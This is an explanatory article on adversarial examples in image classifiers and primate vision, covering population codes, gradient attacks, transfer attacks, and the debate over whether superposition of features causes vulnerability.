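# Population coding in brains and whether biological minds have adversarial weaknesses

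## What are a population code and an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the standard illustration. An image classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but labelled it as a gibbon after the researchers changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The two pictures look identical to a person.

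Brains also recognise objects. They represent information in the joint activity of many neurons, which neuroscientists call a population code. This resemblance raises the question of whether small, calculated changes to an image can mislead a brain too. Artificial networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions (superposition). Activity from one feature then adds a false signal to the reading of another (interference). Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks can exploit this false signal. If the cortex also uses superposition, the argument might apply to it as well.

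### Firing rates, populations and readouts

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre. Most studies of vision reduce the spikes to a firing rate. The experimenter shows an image, counts the spikes over some tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and averages over repeated showings, because the same image rarely produces the same spikes twice. This method ignores the exact timing of each spike. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, a review of work on primates, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) judged that little is lost, because finer timing had added no significant information about which object an animal was viewing, and counts over roughly 50 milliseconds seemed to be enough. They did not rule out codes that depend on timing, which is hard to do because a more complicated code can always be proposed.

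If three neurons respond to a picture at 20, 5 and 0 spikes per second, their response is the point (20, 5, 0) in a space with three axes, one for each neuron. The response of a thousand neurons is a point in a space with a thousand axes, where distance and direction are defined in the same way. Pictures that evoke similar activity correspond to nearby points. The dimensionality of the population is the number of independent directions in which its activity varies, and it can be much lower than the number of neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or the presence of a face, and researchers usually model it as a direction in this space.

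A linear readout turns the point into a decision. It multiplies each firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary through the space, and the weights point at right angles to it. A shift in activity changes the total fastest when it follows the direction of the weights, but even a large shift parallel to the boundary leaves the total unchanged. A downstream neuron can be thought of as computing this sum on its inputs, and the last layer of an artificial classifier computes a sum of this kind for each class.

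The ventral stream is the pathway for recognising objects in primates. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the first visual area of the cortex, V1, then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, IT. Each area lags the one before it by about 10 milliseconds, so activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. Neurons in V1 respond to short edges at a particular orientation, those in V4 to the curvature of an object's outline, and those in IT to more complex shapes (summarised in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, 2026).

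The code becomes easier to read along the way. An object seen from different distances and angles produces a surface of points rather than a single point. DiCarlo and colleagues compare the surfaces of two objects at the early stages to two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, which no flat cut could separate. In IT the surfaces are flatter and further apart, and a linear readout from a few hundred neurons identifies objects with accuracy close to the maximum. The readout needs many neurons because few IT cells are detectors for one thing. A typical cell in their review fired strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had no obvious property in common.

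Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, tested whether such a readout could account for how accurately people recognize objects. They measured the accuracy of 104 people on 64 recognition tests, such as telling cars from other objects or one car from another, and recorded neurons in V4 and IT while two monkeys viewed the same images. Weighted sums of IT firing rates predicted which tests people found easy or hard. Raw pixels, a simulated V1 and the recorded V4 neurons predicted this very poorly. The IT result makes linear readout a reasonable working model of the last step in recognition, but it concerns average accuracy over many ordinary images. An adversarial attack searches for single, unusual images, and a readout that fits the averages could still fail on them.

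### Perturbations, norms and attacks

Let f be a classifier, x an image that f labels correctly, and δ a change to the image. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if f labels it differently and the size of δ is at most ε, a limit called the perturbation budget. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong label beforehand.

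Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An L∞ limit holds every value to the same small change, whereas an L2 limit lets the attacker change some values much more than others. For example, a change with an L2 size of 3 could switch nine values from 0 to 1 or faintly shift the entire picture. Neither norm measures what a viewer would notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used L∞ as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to later research.

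An attacker with full access to a network can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the network's error would rise if that value rose slightly. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradients in this way. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: it moves every value by ε, upwards where that raises the error and downwards elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps,

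x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ],

where ∇L is the gradient of the error at the current image, α is the step size, and Π pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final errors bunched closely together. They took this as evidence that other methods relying on gradients would hardly do better.

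In a transfer attack, which is usually weaker, the attacker computes the perturbation on one system and tries it on another. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Experiments on brains have to use transfer attacks, because nobody can compute a brain's gradients. Experimenters compute the perturbation on an artificial network, the guide model, and then show the result to an animal or a person. At best, they can first fit the guide model to recordings from some of the animal's neurons. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues call this a gray box attack in *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020).

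The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the error most, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the error on that perturbed image. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network made stable against small perturbations, by this or another method, is called a robust model, but it is robust only with respect to a stated norm and budget.

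Some defences only look robust. Gradient masking leaves the network's weakness in place but makes its gradients useless for finding it, so attacks that follow the gradients fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) studied another such defence, a classifier that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and pools the predictions of several layers. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random draws, computed the perturbations on a version with a simpler pooling rule, and applied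 them to the original classifier. Its accuracy dropped to 11%.

This difficulty is extreme in brains. Their responses are noisy and depend on what came before, and an attacker cannot compute their gradients. When a perturbation from a guide model fails to change a monkey's neural responses or a person's judgement, the brain may be robust, or the guide model may have produced the wrong perturbation for that brain.

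### A worked example

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 2/255, or 0.8% of the range, gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 2/255. Its L2 size is the square root of 150,528 (about 388) times 2/255, or about 3.0.

| Change to every value (L∞ size) | L2 size, 224 × 224 colour image | L2 size, 32 × 32 colour image | Mean squared error, 0–255 scale |
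|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 64 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 256 |

The L2 sizes are the largest that each L∞ budget allows, since a real attack may leave some values unchanged. They also depend on resolution, so an L2 budget of 3 is a faint change in the larger image but a much stronger one in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 picture. For this reason, the revised version of the primate study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, reports the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 size divided by the number of values. A mean squared error of 100 corresponds to a change of 10/255 at every value.

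Suppose a linear readout of this image has weights that all have the same size m, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All 150,528 changes then push the total in the same direction, moving it by 150,528 × 2/255 × m, or about 1,181m. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the root mean square) grows only with the square root of the number of values, to 388 × 2/255 × m, or about 3.0m. The aligned perturbation moves the readout about 388 times as far as the typical random one, even though the two are the same size in both norms.

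Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain adversarial examples. Many tiny changes, each harmless alone, add up when they all line up with the weights, and their total effect grows with the number of inputs. In a 32 by 32 colour image, the ratio of the aligned effect to the random one would be only 55. When they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same L∞ size as the attack, the attack still produced an error rate of 86.2%, barely better than with no defence. A network's or brain's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an aligned change.

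The shortest route across the boundary has an L2 length equal to the readout's distance from its threshold divided by the length of the weight vector. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that this route is likely to be short when the weights point in a random direction and the image has many values. But high dimension is not enough, because crossing the boundary is an error only if the correct answer stays the same. The readout's weights must therefore also differ in direction or margin from the rule that determines the correct answer.

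Deep networks are not linear readouts of pixels, so the example should not be treated as a model of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along straight lines from an image and found considerable non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more along adversarial directions than random ones. This contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic of alignment still applies to any stage that computes a weighted sum, including a readout from neurons.

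### When does a person count as fooled?

The textbook definition of an adversarial example uses two classifiers, the one under attack and a "ground truth" that supplies the right answer. For photographs, the ground truth is normally human judgement. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, require that a person would still classify the altered image correctly. If the same rule is applied to people, the classifier under attack is also the ground truth, so whatever a person answers is correct and an adversarial example for humans is impossible by definition.

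Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this by treating the label people had given the clean image as the correct label for the altered one. They had to assume that their perturbations were too small to change the true class, and they acknowledged that the true class is hard to define for an image that is no longer a photograph of anything. They also dropped the common requirement that the change be invisible, because a person who sees a dog instead of a cat in an altered picture has perceived a change.

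Yuan and colleagues went further and measured robustness without reference to a correct answer. They start from an image that viewers classify unambiguously and measure how much it must change before the response changes. This makes robustness a quantity that can be compared across networks, monkeys and people. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, because a better guide model might find a smaller one. Some change also always succeeds, since the experimenter could replace the whole picture. In the revised study, the nearest monkey face was, on average, at a mean squared error of 2,800 from a human face, so an attack is informative only if it works well below that figure.

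Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue for the strict definition. They point out that a network's weakness is alarming because an attacker can start from any image and reach any label. Hard pictures, ambiguous drawings such as the duck-rabbit, and visual illusions don't qualify, because they all depend on special images. Their test case is a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels as a crocodile after an L∞ change of 0.01, which is an L2 size of at most 3.9 in a 224 by 224 image. They conjecture that no change of that size will make a person choose "crocodile" over "banana" when looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

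The conjecture is plausible, partly because people rely heavily on the shapes of objects and such tiny changes cannot alter an object's outline. Wichmann and Geirhos say that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown. Their criterion is the right one for testing whether people fully share the weakness of networks, but it is less useful for comparing degrees of weakness. A viewer who could be misled by a change of 0.02 and one who could be misled only by a new picture would both pass.

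Part of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether a calculated perturbation influences responses at all. This is the easiest to answer yes to, because a slight but reliable shift in choices is enough, provided it exceeds the shift produced by an equally large but misdirected change. Elsayed and colleagues therefore flipped each perturbation upside down as a control for loss of image quality. The second question is how large a change must be to switch the response. That threshold means little without the corresponding threshold for a network and the distance between ordinary images of the two categories. The third is whether viewers notice the change, which must be measured separately. The perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues, at 32/255, were plainly visible, yet people with unlimited time still put the images in their original class.

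## Does packing many features into few neurons make a network easy to attack?

A layer of 80 neurons has room for only 80 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents 400 features in that layer must give them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when each feature is rarely active. They also suggested that an attacker could exploit the overlaps by slightly changing many unrelated features to produce a false reading of the one that matters.

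### How overlapping directions produce a false signal

Suppose a layer represents M features in d dimensions. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activity of the layer is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with one term for each feature.

A linear readout of feature j uses vⱼ as its weights. The result is

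vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), where the sum runs over every feature except j.

The first term is the activation of feature j, which the readout should return. The sum is the interference. The overlap between two directions, vᵢ · vⱼ, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart.

Every overlap can be zero only if there are at most d features. However the directions are arranged, the squares of a feature's overlaps with all M features, itself included, add up to at least M/d on average across the features. (The M-by-M table of overlaps has eigenvalues that sum to M, at most d of them are non-zero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal.) Each feature's overlap with itself contributes 1, so its overlaps with the other features contribute at least M/d − 1 on average. If the directions are spread evenly, they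 contribute exactly M/d − 1 for every feature.

For 400 features in 80 dimensions, the floor is 400/80 − 1 = 4. Spread over the 399 other features, that gives an average squared overlap of about 0.01 and a typical overlap of 0.1, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. If an ordinary image activates four other features at strength 1, their positive and negative overlaps with feature j partly cancel, and the typical interference is √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. A later stage can remove this interference by subtracting 0.4 and replacing any negative result with zero. This also removes the interference when four overlaps of 0.1 all have the same sign, because they add up to only 0.4.

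An attacker can choose how to change the other features. If the changes have a total L2 size of 1, they interfere most with feature j when each feature changes in proportion to its overlap with j. The interference then equals the square root of the summed squared overlaps, √(400/80 − 1) = 2, so the changes raise the readout of feature j by twice as much as feature j itself would at strength 1. Each of the 399 other features needs to change by only about 0.05. Changes of the same total size with random signs would typically move the readout by 0.1, so the chosen changes are about 20 times as effective. If activations cannot fall below zero and the other features start at zero, the attacker can use only the features with positive overlaps, roughly half of them, and the maximum drops to about 1.4.

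A better readout would not solve the problem, because the 399 small changes together shift the layer's activity by exactly 2vⱼ, the same shift that feature j would cause at strength 2. Any later stage that takes input only from this layer receives the same activity in both cases.

The table shows what happens as the number of features grows while the number of active ones stays at four.

| Features in 80 dimensions | Typical overlap | Typical interference from four active features | Largest interference from a change of L2 size 1 |
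|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 9.9 |

As a network adds features, interference on ordinary inputs soon levels off, but the worst case keeps growing. Ordinary training penalises only errors on ordinary inputs, so it does little to stop a network from adding features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, draw the same contrast informally: standard training reduces the average interference, whereas adversarial training reduces the worst. They also point to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random signals, but not for signals an adversary has chosen.

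The calculation assumes the attacker can set the features directly, but a real attacker can change only pixels. How much the pixels must change to move 399 hidden features by 0.05 each, in the right directions, depends on all the layers before them. Gorton and Lewis argue that depth helps the attacker, because false activations in one layer become inputs for attacking the next. That is possible, but a layer can also weaken a disturbance, so the calculation alone doesn't show how vulnerable a deep network is.

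### Tests in networks small enough to measure

Elhage and colleagues worked with networks in which the inputs are themselves the features, so the missing step does not arise. Each input is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the inputs into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W holds the feature directions, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most inputs are active at once, the trained network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions and drops the less important ones. It keeps more features when inputs are mostly zero, storing the extra ones first in opposed pairs, with each pair sharing one line through the space, and then in more crowded arrangements.

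Elhage and colleagues measured vulnerability by allowing changes of up to 10% of the average L2 norm of an input. Attacks that followed the gradient did poorly on the sparsest networks because the output units were silent about 99% of the time and so gave no gradient, a problem called gradient masking. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition set in, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This fits the arithmetic above, since an attacker who may change feature j as well as the others can shift j's readout by √(M/d), a squared error of M/d.

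Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, with each feature active all the time in some and as little as a tenth of the time in others. They then attacked the networks with a gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid the masking. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into opposed pairs. When they used the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

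This design has a weakness, because changing how often features are active also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis think this biases the test against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer output units active for an attack to pass through. They avoided most of this problem in a second experiment by keeping the data the same and training new networks on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The new networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the robust network they examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, and found that it reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the size of the input.

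Stevinson and colleagues turned the reconstruction task into a classification task. The input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network squeezes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then calculates a score for each class. Because the rule for the correct class is exact, the researchers could recompute the right answer after every attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the right one. This avoids a difficulty with photographs, which need a human judge.

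For such a network, the most efficient attack has a simple formula. Let Wₑ be the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and let wₛ and wₜ be the readout weights of the correct class and of the attacker's target class. A change δ to the input alters the gap between the two scores by (wₜ − wₛ) · Wₑδ. For a fixed L2 size, this is largest when δ points along

Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

Attacks look arbitrary because, under the formula, the best attack raises or lowers the evidence for every class in proportion to that class's overlap with wₜ − wₛ. For example, an attack that turns class 2 into class 6 also raises the evidence for class 4 if the direction of class 4 points partly towards class 6 and away from class 2, even though class 4 is neither the source nor the target.

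Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions gave 0.00. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and an attack that follows gradients should end up close to it. The match therefore confirms that the attack works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

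Removing the compression gives better evidence. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation limit tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as the researchers added classes while keeping the layer's width fixed. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

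### Why an attack on one network works on another

Rotating all the feature directions in a layer together doesn't change how much any two of them overlap. If two networks differ only by such a rotation of their input and readout weights, the formula gives the same best attack for both. Stevinson and colleagues therefore predicted that the more similarly training had arranged two networks' features, the better attacks would transfer between them.

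They varied how the features were arranged by changing which inputs tended to be active together, using seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks that started from different random weights ended up with features at different angles, and an attack computed on one network succeeded on another 5% of the time. When the inputs were active in pairs, the features in each pair settled at right angles to each other, but the rest of the arrangement could still vary, and the success rate rose to 33%. When all the classes were correlated in a ring, so that each was often active with its neighbours, every network learned almost the same arrangement and the success rate reached 98%. Each figure is an average over 45 pairs of networks.

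This result matters for experiments on brains, which have to rely on perturbations transferring from a guide model. If the explanation is right, such a perturbation can exploit interference in a brain only to the extent that the brain's features overlap in the same pattern as the model's. Training the model on images similar to those the brain has seen might make the patterns more alike, but the toy networks also shared an architecture and a task. If the brain and the model both have superposition but arrange their features differently, we would expect the transfer to fail.

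### Do attacks on image classifiers follow the overlaps?

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues looked only at the last step, where the directions for the classes can be read directly from the weights. They trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, on four sets of photographs, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they made one list of how strongly the perturbation pushed each class score, measured by gradients at the pixels, and another of how strongly each class's direction overlapped with the direction from the correct class to the target. They left the correct class and the target out of both lists because the attack fixes their signs in advance.

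In one example, a perturbation that changed the classification of an image from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the averages for the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on clean images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the two lists |
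|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect also appears without an artificially narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions using different amounts of weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Compression is also common in practice. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

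Two things limit what these correlations can prove. First, with only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so a perturbation that moves the activity towards the target must also change the other scores in roughly the predicted pattern. This geometry nearly guarantees a high correlation in the narrowest networks. Second, the correlation describes only the form of successful attacks, not how many succeed or how small they can be. In the last row of the table, with ten dimensions for ten classes, the pattern has almost vanished, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which usually have far more than ten dimensions at that stage, are easy to attack. If interference explains their weakness, most of that interference must arise in earlier layers, where the features are unknown.

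### Does robust training reduce superposition?

To study the earlier layers, researchers have to estimate which features they contain. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity by adding up a few directions from a long list. They then treat the directions on the list as features.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 classifiers. Other researchers had adversarially trained these classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a network with fewer features and less overlap should be easier to decompose. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training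 might also confine the activity to fewer dimensions or remove fine detail, and either change would make reconstruction easier regardless of how much the features overlap.

They also counted how many directions each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average, and images perturbed by projected gradient descent activated 351. Images perturbed by weaker, single-step attacks activated 128. The interference account predicts a large increase, but one might also see it if the autoencoder, trained on normal activity, needed more directions to describe any unusual activity. A comparison with images that are unusual for other reasons, such as heavy random noise, would help separate the two explanations.

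The main contrary result comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They reasoned that if superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Their measure starts from a sparse autoencoder and works out each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

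and they define superposition as F divided by the number of neurons. If 50 features have equal shares, F is 50. If a few features account for nearly all the activation, F is close to that smaller number, even when hundreds more appear occasionally. In toy networks where they could check the measure against the known weights, the correlation was 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained several kinds of network on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and neurons. F rose in some networks and fell in others. With two classes, it rose to as much as twice its starting value, but with ten it often fell, by up to 60%. Network size also mattered. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features however easy the task was, whereas those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early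 layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose as much as fourfold.

They explain this by how much capacity a network has left after learning its task. A small network with a hard task has none, so to become robust it has to give up some features, and those that remain can be further apart. They call this the scarcity regime, and it matches the original prediction. A large network with an easy task has unused capacity, so adversarial training can add features that help defend it. They call this the abundance regime. The distinction may also reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 networks had to separate 1,000 classes and so probably had little capacity to spare.

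The abundance regime refutes the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that interference causes vulnerability. F counts features but doesn't directly measure how much their directions overlap. A layer of 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have a separate dimension for each. Even with more than 512 features, the extra ones could lie at right angles to the directions that decide the class. Bereska and colleagues also report patterns that their two regimes don't explain, such as networks gaining features under mild adversarial training and losing them under stronger training. They recommend using F only to compare networks analysed in the same way, because its absolute value depends on the autoencoder's settings.

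### How interference fits with other explanations

Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in practice, because other good explanations already existed. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it might be the primary cause. They list six facts it could explain: adversarial examples exist in nearly all networks, look like noise, and transfer between networks; adversarial training is resource-intensive and lowers accuracy on clean images; robust networks are easier to interpret; and networks can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. Most of these facts were known before anyone proposed the explanation, so they support it less than successful predictions would have. Rival explanations also fit several of them.

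The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is compatible with the interference explanation, because both rely on small, aligned changes adding up. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement in which linearity makes the attack possible and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. But the linear explanation doesn't require superposition. A single readout of pixel values is highly sensitive to an aligned change even though there are no other features to interfere with it.

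Other explanations start from the number of input dimensions. A simplified version spreads the inputs evenly over the surface of a sphere in 150,528 dimensions and supposes that a classifier is wrong on a cap covering 1% of the surface. In so many dimensions, nearly all points lie very close to the plane through the centre that is parallel to the cap's edge, and the edge is close to that plane too. A typical input is therefore only about 0.6% of the sphere's radius away from an error, although two random inputs are about 141% of the radius apart. An error region of another shape with the same area would tend to be even closer. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier represents anything, so it would apply equally to a network without superposition and to a brain. Its weak point is the assumption that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs fill a tiny and highly structured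 part of the space of possible images, so these distances may not hold for them.

The feature-packing explanation conflicts most sharply with the view that networks rely on patterns that do predict the class but are too faint or fragile for people to use. The best evidence for that view is a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which is also the source of the last fact on Gorton and Lewis's list. They perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify clean images, which suggests that the perturbations contained real information about the classes.

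Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack through interference also activates genuine features, though weakly and in unusual combinations, and that a new network can learn from them. This is coherent, especially since Stevinson and colleagues found that different networks arrange features similarly when trained on correlated data. Still, the fragile-pattern view explains the experiment more directly, because it doesn't require the two networks to have the same overlaps between features.

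The two views also differ on whether giving the same features more dimensions would make a network harder to attack. It should help if the weakness comes from overlaps between features, but it would leave the network just as exposed if the weakness comes from what the network has learned to rely on. Stevinson and colleagues take a middle position, in which the same feature can be fragile or robust depending on how its direction lies relative to the decision. On this account, some fragility comes from how features are encoded, but that does not show that all of it does.

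### How common is superposition in real networks?

If trained networks contain little superposition, interference cannot explain much of their weakness to attack. Until recently, most interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, assumed that superposition was widespread. They had found many neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition was the leading explanation.

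Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, rejected it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, which came from an image classifier called InceptionV1. One well-known circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who discovered the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and attributes the muddled neurons in the last layer to the network's design. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, using the same data and the same number of neurons, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Networks trained over a 300-fold range of sizes also stayed mostly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for all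 cars, and did not combine unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The estimate is rough, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. An inventive observer can also find a theme in almost any list of examples, so the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire. It concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

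Work at other organisations suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

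*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the conclusion that networks are "clean". Tigges and colleagues had shown that one model could keep only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons for each word or word fragment it processed, with its prediction error rising by 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both quantities matter for interference, because more simultaneous activity adds terms to the sum, while more dimensions allow smaller overlaps.

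A transformer has blocks of neurons that compute and a shared channel, the residual stream, which every block reads from and adds its results to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the shared channel, where the need for space is greatest, but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, clear neurons and superposition can exist in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues designed the narrow layer in their toy task to imitate the shared channel, so their mechanism would still apply.

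The dispute affects the interference theory less than it seems to, partly because most of the new evidence is about language models, and only Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 concerns image classifiers. More importantly, a neuron's behaviour on ordinary inputs reveals little about the worst case. In the example with 400 features, typical interference was only 0.2 and a simple threshold removed it, but an attack on the same layer could produce a false signal of 2. A more direct test would be to attack Cammarata's retrained classifier and compare it with the original at the same accuracy. If it is just as easy to fool, tangled neurons were never the main problem. If it is much harder to fool, the interference theory gains its first strong support from a realistic vision network.

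### Sufficient in principle, but not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Superposition is indeed unnecessary, because an attacker can fool a single linear readout of pixels, which has none. This is consistent with the result that attacks vanish without compression in the toy task. A network with enough dimensions can represent that task's correct rule exactly, so removing the overlaps removes every source of error. Nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising a dog, and a classifier of photographs would still have other errors to exploit even if its features were all at right angles.

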